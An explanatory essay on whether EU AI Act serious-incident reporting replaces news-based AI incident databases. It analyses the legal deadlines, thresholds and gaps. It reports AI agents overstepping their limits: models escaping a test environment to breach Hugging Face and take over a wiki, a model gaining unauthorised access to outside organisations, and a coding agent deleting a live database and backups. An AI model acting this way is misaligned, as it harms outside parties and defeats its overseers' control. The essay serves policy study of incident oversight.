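# Does serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act make news-based AI incident databases obsolete?

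## What is a news-based AI incident database, and why might a reporting law replace it?

An AI incident database is a collection of cases in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such information: preventing repeat failures, spotting new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work, and estimating risks for insurers. The people who started the first AI incident databases had no power to demand information, so they relied on what was already public, mostly press reports.

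Three of these collections try to cover AI harms in general: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, singles them out in its *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*. The other collections CSET surveyed specialise, one in lawsuits and one in the vulnerabilities of AI systems.

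The European Union has since created a legal duty to report. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on artificial intelligence that bans a few uses and puts most of its obligations on AI that could do serious damage. The Act distinguishes the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank uses it to fill vacancies, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of machinery. Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable of the models that serve many purposes, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

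The reporting duty applies to a "serious incident", the Act's term for an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, in most cases the country's market surveillance authority. Reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk go to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The duty for high-risk systems does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed it.

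### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database started in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to its founder, Sean McGregor. The database's own posts date its public launch to November 2020. Anyone can submit a source by entering its web address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then decides whether the source describes a new event, an event already in the database, or nothing that belongs there.

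Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. A system does not meet that condition if roughly the same harm would probably have happened without it. If a bank employee stops a customer from wiring money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice, the case counts as a near harm because someone outside the system prevented the loss. If a robot detects its own erratic movement and shuts itself down, the case usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody acts on is normally not listed as an incident either.

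An article about a known event becomes another "report" under the existing entry. A new event gets a number, called its incident ID. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, enters a date, and fills in four fields: the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer, the parties who suffered or nearly suffered harm, and the systems involved. The editors constantly use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" because they record public allegations and do not try to settle whether they are true.

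The database also accepts sources other than newspapers. In 2026 a developer published a Substack post titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS". Editors stored it as AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) and attached it to Incident 1424, which also includes a second report. According to the incident's title, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted the live infrastructure, database and backup snapshots of a site named DataTalks.Club. Atherton and McGregor rank regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures above journalism as the founding source for an entry, provided that the public can read them. The database relies heavily on press reports because those are what is available.

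The AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor. Atherton, the lead editor, also teaches English at Georgetown and has contributed 902 incidents, about half of all the incident numbers issued. The database's parent organisation, the tax-exempt Responsible AI Collaborative, asks the public for donations, and the Digital Safety Research Institute, a partner since February 2024, provides engineers. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, January 2026) began a series of posts on the project's funding needs.

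The collection has still grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a count of more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By 14 May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. From May to July the editors added 148 incident IDs and reached number 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). A later entry, number 1783, concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents say that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

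The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, has a broader scope. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and it can include public disputes over a system as well as injuries. OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, says the repository began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open resource independent of government and industry. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, by giving a real name, an email address and a short account of what happened and when. AIAAIC then reviews the submission against criteria in its user guide. It is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system helped to cause the controversy.

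Each AIAAIC entry is a row in a spreadsheet with a title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, and a link to a longer description. beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* reports more than 1,000 entries. The notice is undated but mentions GPT-4, so the figure dates from 2023 or later, and the present total is probably higher. On the front page of a 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, AIAAIC asks for volunteers and reserves its data on the impact of incidents for premium members.

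The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses software to select incidents from news articles. The articles come from Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 a day. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD classes it as a "hazard".

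One recent case shows how the pipeline works. In Indiana, police arrested a state trooper on charges of official misconduct and fraud, after the trooper allegedly used an AI-powered licence-plate reader to track an ex-husband's car. By the method in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the story took the following route:

- Event Registry grouped the press articles about the arrest into one event and tagged it with an AI-related concept.
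- A small language model, GPT-4o mini, let the event through a first filter, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classified it as an incident.
- The models then judged the articles one by one. Had most of them come out as hazards, the label would have changed.
- Another model, o3-mini, wrote a title and summary from three articles in different outlets and filled in the remaining fields.
- The software compared the summary with the ten most similar entries already on file, found no match and opened a new one.

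The result appeared in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, dated 1 December 2026. The listing gives the harm type as "human or fundamental rights", the industry as government, security and defence, and the system's task as recognition. The software entered "general public" under affected stakeholders, although the incident affected one man, whose former wife was following his car. The listing does not name the maker of the plate reader.

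On that date the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but the two totals count different things. The monitor's newest hazards include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices. The AI Incident Database's editors would reject both. Some of the monitor's incidents are also minor. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off a chatbot that had sworn at a customer and written rude poems about the company. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) gives a machine-written explanation that the event was included because it harmed DPD's reputation, which is not obviously one of the four harms in the definition.

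The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it accepts that the incidents it finds are probably only a subset of those that happen. It is developing a form for open submissions and plans to add court rulings and supervisory authorities' decisions.

### The case for replacement

A regulator with a reporting law behind it can make a company answer questions, which none of these projects can do. The provider holds the logs and knows which version of a system was running, when that version changed, and often how many other customers had the same one. Much of the database editors' trouble comes from missing facts like these. Paeth and colleagues describe crashes of autonomous vehicles in which the public reports lack the technical detail needed to tell one cause from another. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal,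 in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That incident has no clear starting date because the public record doesn't show when the faulty components entered the process, though whoever ran the system could presumably have looked up the date. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) argued in slides for the NIST workshop that a mandatory repository under federal oversight "would enable first-hand, validated reports".

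A law can also require everyone to report incidents in the same format. CSET observes that the three general databases each developed their own categories of incident and harm, and that their conflicting definitions make the data hard to compare. The AI Act has a single definition of a serious incident for the whole EU, and the Commission published a draft template for reporting these incidents in September 2025.

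A company that discovers a failure in its own product and tells no one will usually stay out of a news-based database, and it has good reason to prefer that. Under the Act, it risks a penalty for staying silent. The legal duty also doesn't depend on whether a journalist finds the story interesting, whereas Mengesha and colleagues find that news-sourced databases lean towards dramatic events reported in English.

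Dependence on news coverage also makes trends in the databases hard to interpret. Incidents reported in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October, according to figures cited in TIME (Booth, 2026). The rise could reflect more harm, more users, or more reporters covering AI, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to divide harm by exposure, as epidemiologists do, but for most kinds of AI harm there are no public figures on how many people use a system. Providers have those figures, and a regulator is much better placed than a volunteer to request them.

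Official records would also be more secure than a database that depends on donations and the stamina of one or two editors. The AI Incident Database itself cites government precedents among the models for its work, including the US Federal Aviation Administration and FARS, the US government's register of fatal road crashes. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that could not be properly compared.

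McGregor himself wants governments to collect safety statistics. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without them, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. In June 2026 he published *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), which advises corporations and governments on setting up their own catalogues.

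This reasoning suggests that the databases are a stopgap, because volunteers collecting news reports would have little to add once companies must report incidents themselves. That is an inference from the design of the law, and advocates of mandatory reporting do not go that far. Carnegie Mellon listed its federal repository among ideas for augmenting existing practice. CSET recommends combining mandatory reporting with voluntary reports and reports from the public, though one of the two researchers behind that recommendation, Heather Frase, now sits on the AI Incident Database's board. The inference also holds only if the European duty to report covers the events the databases now record and people outside the regulators can read what companies submit.

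## What does the AI Act require to be reported, to whom and by when?

Article 73 of the AI Act contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(c) the one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both apply to serious incidents. Article 3(49) lists the four harms that make an incident serious, whether the AI system leads to them directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
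- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list of four harms closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces in a footnote. The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The Commission's examples of incidents are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A provider has to report such a fault only if it leads to one of the four harms.

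### High-risk systems

Under Article 73 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), the provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, the Commission uses the deployer's place of business to determine the country.

A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. Even if the cause is still unclear, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the report is due immediately if a causal link is even suspected. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that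 harms people's collective interests in several member states.

Under the draft guidance, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The AI Incident Database's editors apply much the same test. A malfunction can also cause harm through a human decision, for example when an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

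Article 73 lets providers send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, because few will understand a failure within two days. For example, the Commission expects an initial report even if nobody can yet tell whether a power station's outage is irreversible.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The Commission's examples include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files.

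The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission should therefore have a record of these incidents for the whole EU.

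A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations.

These interpretations could still change. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have published a final version. The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in an ellipsis, and a sentence on when providers should contact certification bodies stops at the colon. The entry on the Commission's role is one line about an alert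 system.

### A worked example

One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Suppose that a retailer in Lyon uses such a system, which a software firm in Munich first put on the market in January 2028. The steps might run as follows:

- 6 March 2028: The retailer's personnel office notices that the system has rejected almost every applicant with a North African name.
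- 7 March: The retailer informs the software firm, within the 24 hours of the draft guidance, and then the French market surveillance authority.
- 14 March: The firm's engineers find that the system gives these applicants lower scores. A causal link is now at least reasonably likely, so the firm must report to the French authority at once. It sends an initial report that leaves the root cause open.
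- 14 March, or very soon after: The authority notifies the Commission and informs the French bodies that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the notice to the Commission "immediately", without a figure in days.
- 21 March: The authority's seven days for taking appropriate measures run out.
- 22 March: This would have been the last day for the firm's report if its engineers had still been searching for the cause, counting 15 days from when the firm heard of the problem.

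Article 73 sets no date for the complete report.

The retailer made the hiring decisions but considered only applications that had passed the automated check, so the Commission treats the system as an indirect cause. The Commission also assumes in this example that there were enough rejections to meet its condition that a rights violation be large in scale.

If the software firm had not replied by 8 March, the retailer would have had to report the incident and investigate it itself. If the firm's system had been rejecting applicants in the same way in three member states at once, the case might have been a widespread infringement, with a report due by 9 March. Vendors often sell recruitment software across borders, so the two-day limit for such infringements could matter more for discrimination cases than the general 15-day rule suggests.

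The firm would enter its report in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft template that accompanies the guidance. In the first section, the firm names the receiving authority and gives the dates of the incident, the date of detection and the date on which the "manufacturer" realised that it had to report. The authority can use these dates to check whether the firm met its deadline. The firm also marks the report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the template has five sections, and the later ones cover the system and the incident itself.

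If the retailer had bought its system from a company that also makes the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75(1a), which the Digital Omnibus added, would require the report to go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. For example, if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool running on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, whereas an independent start-up using the same model would report to the national authority. The AI Office also receives reports on high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Reports on systems for critical infrastructure, the courts and some other uses still go to national authorities if the system's only link to the AI Office is that its developer also made the model.

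The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but unlike Article 73, the article sets no limit in days. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) also does not fit models exactly, because it refers to AI systems and a model is only a component of a system. The draft guidance acknowledges this gap and refers providers to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

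Commitment 9 of the Code deals with serious incidents, and it has its own deadlines. The law firm BCLP gives two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists limits of 10 and 15 days. The deadlines largely match those of Article 73:

| Consequence of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
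|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm covered by the definition | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code, although BCLP attributes it to the Act. Such breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49), so the Code covers more than the statutory definition.

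After the first report, the Code requires companies to send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). They have to describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the corrective action, and to analyse the root cause. The European Commission's template for reporting the information required under Commitment 9 dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

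Companies that follow the Code must also look for incidents outside their own records, in media reports, research papers and incident databases. The public databases are thus one of the official system's sources, at least for general-purpose models. If the databases closed, companies would have one fewer way to learn of harms that their customers had not reported.

The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must still report, but only "without undue delay".

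### What applies in December 2026

The dates for high-risk systems are hard to pin down. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk AI. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amended Article 113, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not give it a later date.

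Commentators differ on when the reporting duty applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats incident reporting as having applied to providers of AI in those regulated products since 2 August 2026. On this reading, the Omnibus brought the duty forward, since the rules for such products had not been due until August 2027. Writing at the time of the provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the rules on high-risk systems that lawmakers planned to delay.

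Read literally, Article 73 has applied since August. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and has not yet taken effect. The deployer's duty to alert the provider is in Section 3, so it has not taken effect either.

Article 111(2) also suggests that the duty has no practical effect yet. It exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start, which includes every system on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An authority therefore probably couldn't penalise any company for failing to report before December 2027, though only a court could settle the question.

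The same exemption will probably keep the number of reports low at first. If a provider launched a recruitment system in 2025 and does not significantly redesign it, private employers can keep using it after December 2027 without the Act's high-risk rules applying. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a redesign.

Article 73 no longer applies to machinery at all, although the draft guidance still includes machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products with their own safety laws and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including those on incidents, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

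The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The penalties depend on who supervises the company. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Member states set the penalties for the companies they supervise. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act. It can also demand periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover from a company that refuses to answer questions or submit to an inspection.

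Companies have already reported incidents to the Commission. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones.

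In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that the Act required this report, because the event did not clearly cause any of the four harms. The Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders cannot check whether it was on time.

By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The question about numbers suggests that the reports had not yet given the Commission a complete count, although follow-up questions are a normal part of supervision.

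## Which incidents would the law miss, and which would the news miss?

Many AI systems that harm people are not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out general chatbots, coding assistants, and voice and image generators. Article 73 therefore does not apply when a coding agent wipes a customer's database, as Claude Code reportedly did at DataTalks.Club, even if the loss is large.

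Article 55 covers some of these products through the models they contain, but only if the model carries systemic risk. The makers of other general-purpose models have no comparable obligations, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE also points out that the EU's general market surveillance rules require providers of all relevant AI systems to report suspected risks. A company with a dangerous product outside the high-risk list must therefore still report suspected risks, but Article 73's deadlines don't apply.

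### Thresholds

The Act requires a report only if harm has happened. If a university's admissions system ranked every applicant wrongly but a clerk noticed before the letters went out, the provider would not have to report the error. The AI Incident Database would accept the case as a near harm, as long as someone made it public.

The Act doesn't use the term "near miss", but Hennis counts three places where the Code of Practice does. Companies that signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and after one they may have to update their report on a model or reassess their whole safety framework. They should therefore be keeping track of near misses, but they don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

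Small harms can also add up without becoming reportable. Gomez and colleagues compared the Act with SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). They found no mechanism for combining related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. The first gap matters for software with many small customers. If 200 shops use the same hiring program and each turns away two applicants unfairly, the provider has 400 cases even though no single shop has a large problem.

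In paragraph 26 of its draft guidance, the European Commission limits the reporting of fundamental rights violations to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", although Article 3(49) does not say that such a violation must be serious. The Commission's reason is that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that call for no action.

The draft does not specify how many people must be affected for harm to count as large-scale, and one of its examples of indirect harm involves a single person who loses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in wholesale financial markets, complains about this inconsistency in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It wants objective criteria and cites the draft's rule on property as a model. Under that rule,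 damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The scale condition would exclude the case of the Indiana trooper who allegedly tracked an ex-husband's car, even if it had happened in Europe, because it concerned one man. The draft might also exclude it as harm due to "wrong, unexpected use" by the people operating the system. But providers have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is not hard to foresee that a police officer might spy on a former partner.

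The case happened in Indiana, so no member state's authority would receive a report on it under Article 73. Article 55 does not limit reporting by where an incident happens.

### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Some serious failures of high-risk AI are not reported under Article 73 because another EU law already covers them. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of violations of fundamental rights. If a program that reads scans misses a tumour, the manufacturer has to report the patient's injury under the medical device rules instead. But the Commission's draft guidance uses a misread scan as an example of indirect harm, which could easily lead a hospital to expect an Article 73 report.

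Article 73 has a similar exemption for high-risk uses that fall under equivalent reporting laws, and the Commission reads it broadly. Its draft requires only rights violations to be reported under the AI Act in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. Operators already have to report disruptions under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. For financial companies, the Commission treats the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as the equivalent law.

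The Commission's examples show which incidents would still be reported under the AI Act. In one, a system that decides where to cut power during a shortage keeps choosing poor districts because it uses a proxy for household income. In another, a lending model uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. A blackout that hit rich and poor districts alike would be reported only to the other regulators.

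On this reading, Article 73's two-day deadline for infrastructure failures would apply to few incidents. But an earlier passage of the same draft treats an irreversible disruption that a company has reported under NIS2 as also being a serious incident under the AI Act. The Commission will have to clarify in the final guidance which of the two it means.

Article 73 doesn't cover AI in cars, aircraft or marine equipment, because the EU considers the separate laws on those products sufficient. Crashes and injuries in these sectors may still reach a regulator. But the reports will be spread across several authorities, and anyone counting AI failures would probably have to separate them from ordinary equipment faults and cyberattacks. As a modest remedy, AFME proposes adding a field to the template for the reference number of any report on the same event under another law.

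Industry wants even wider exemptions. The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2025), asked the Commission to define serious incidents proportionately and to align the rules with existing laws. Hadrien Valembois of BSA argued that if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become noisy, expensive and worse at finding the serious cases. The Act does not require that, but the concern is more reasonable for borderline cases. AFME notes that the draft combines merely "likely" causes with indirect ones and gives no numbers for either.

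AFME wants a "report once" principle that would exempt incidents from Article 73 if they are reportable under an equivalent law, even if they violated fundamental rights. AFME says it cannot identify an incident that would fall outside all of DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it believes that reporting a rights violation under the AI Act would duplicate a GDPR report. If the Commission agreed, banks would report almost nothing under Article 73.

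AFME's argument is weak for discrimination, because the GDPR article it cites concerns personal data breaches, such as leaks and losses of data. A lending model that rejects people by postcode may involve no breach and work exactly as its designers intended. AFME has a stronger case when it asks why deployers get 24 hours to report and providers get 15 days, and whether a deployer must still report once the provider has done so.

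### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five kinds of incident, assuming each happens in the EU after the high-risk rules start to apply.

| Case | Article 73 | Article 55 | News-based database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program misreads a hospital scan and the patient suffers harm | No, because the medical device rules apply | Normally no | Only if the patient, a court or a journalist makes it public |
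| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, if the discrimination is large in scale | Possibly, if the tool runs on a model with systemic risk | Only if somebody notices the pattern and publicises it |
| A self-driving car crashes and injures someone | No, because vehicle law applies | Normally no | Very likely |
| A fraudster clones a relative's voice and obtains money | No, because voice generators are not on the high-risk list | Unlikely | Yes, if the victim or the police go public |
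| A person dies after long conversations with a chatbot | Normally no | Yes, if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk that contributed to the death | Yes, if the family or a court makes it public |

Voice-clone fraud probably fails every legal test for a reportable incident. Many cloning programs are specialised products that don't rely on a systemic-risk model, the criminal is neither the provider nor an employer using the system at work, and the Commission's definition of property damage fits a broken machine better than money lost from a bank account. The draft guidance does not discuss such fraud. The AI Incident Database accepts these cases, even when someone stops the scam in time.

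In the chatbot case involving the Lebanese boy, the database's editors recorded the parents' allegation without having to judge whether it was true. Under Article 55, however, the provider is the first to judge whether its model led to a death, and a company that sees no link will not file a report. The regulator may then learn of the death from the newspapers.

Of the five, the law clearly does better than the news only on the hiring tool. Reporters readily pursue car crashes and chatbot deaths, but biased hiring software can run for years without producing a story.

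### Models that escape a test

According to Tech Policy Press, two OpenAI models were involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about it.

The Act mostly does not cover models that are still in the lab. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, and the duties in Article 55 begin to apply once it is. OpenAI has said that the main driver of the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

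Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. He considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. He notes that aviation does not have this gap, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act does not apply to development and testing.

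The Commission takes a different view. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an official told Euronews the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

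The exemption's text gives the Commission some support, because it expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions. No court has decided how that exception applies when a company meant to contain the test but the model got out anyway, and MLex (2026) points out that the answer is unclear.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch warn that a similar incident may escape the duty, and the arguments on both sides suggest that little would have to change for that to happen. If every model in an incident were unreleased, a company would have a stronger case that Article 55 did not apply. If the victim had no European customers, the Commission's theory would no longer cover the incident. The company could still choose to report, and the Code makes that easier with a recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

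OpenAI's conduct since July suggests that companies may not always report an incident when it is unclear whether they have to. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading the term "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been no serious harm and so nothing to report.

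Tests are now producing many more such events. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, recorded 19 cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Article 55 places the reporting duty on providers, so a government tester that discovers such behaviour does not have to report it to the AI Office. All of these cases are public because somebody chose to publish them, so a news-based database can include them however lawyers interpret Article 2(8).

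### What reporters cannot see

When a biased program turns down a job applicant, the applicant usually gets a standard refusal and doesn't know whom else it turned down. Most of the Commission's examples of large-scale rights violations are similarly hard for the people affected to recognize. A household that loses power does not know that the system chose its street using a proxy for income. Usually only the provider, the deployer or an authority with access to their data can compare the thousands of decisions needed to reveal these harms.

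The Act's scale condition excludes cases with a single, identifiable victim, which news stories often depend on, and keeps statistical patterns, which reporters seldom have the data to find. For discrimination by high-risk systems, reports under the Act and news-based databases could therefore each miss most of what the other contains.

News coverage is also weak on causes. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not explained how the models in the Hugging Face incident had worked together or whether its internal controls had failed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published 13 points for OpenAI to explore. The security firm Penligent listed eight undisclosed aspects of the attack, including basics such as which models took part, what their task was and what they accessed.

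A month later, OpenAI published a technical report disclosing that it had missed several warning signs before the breach or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A database editor working in July could have recorded the date, the victim and the developer, but not OpenAI's failure to heed the warning signs, which might be the most important fact for preventing a repeat. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

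An official report should contain much of this, since the Code requires a root cause analysis, which a short database entry has little room for. AFME suggests letting companies attach logs and the versions of models and datasets to their Article 73 reports. The advantage of a database entry is that it links to accounts by victims, lawyers and outside researchers, who may contradict the company, whereas the official report gives only the company's account until an authority investigates.

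A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers, not OpenAI's own monitoring, found the wiki that the company's agents had taken over. According to Bot Mutiny, the independent experts who advise the Commission on general-purpose AI have raised the concern that many incidents at the leading laboratories may go unreported.

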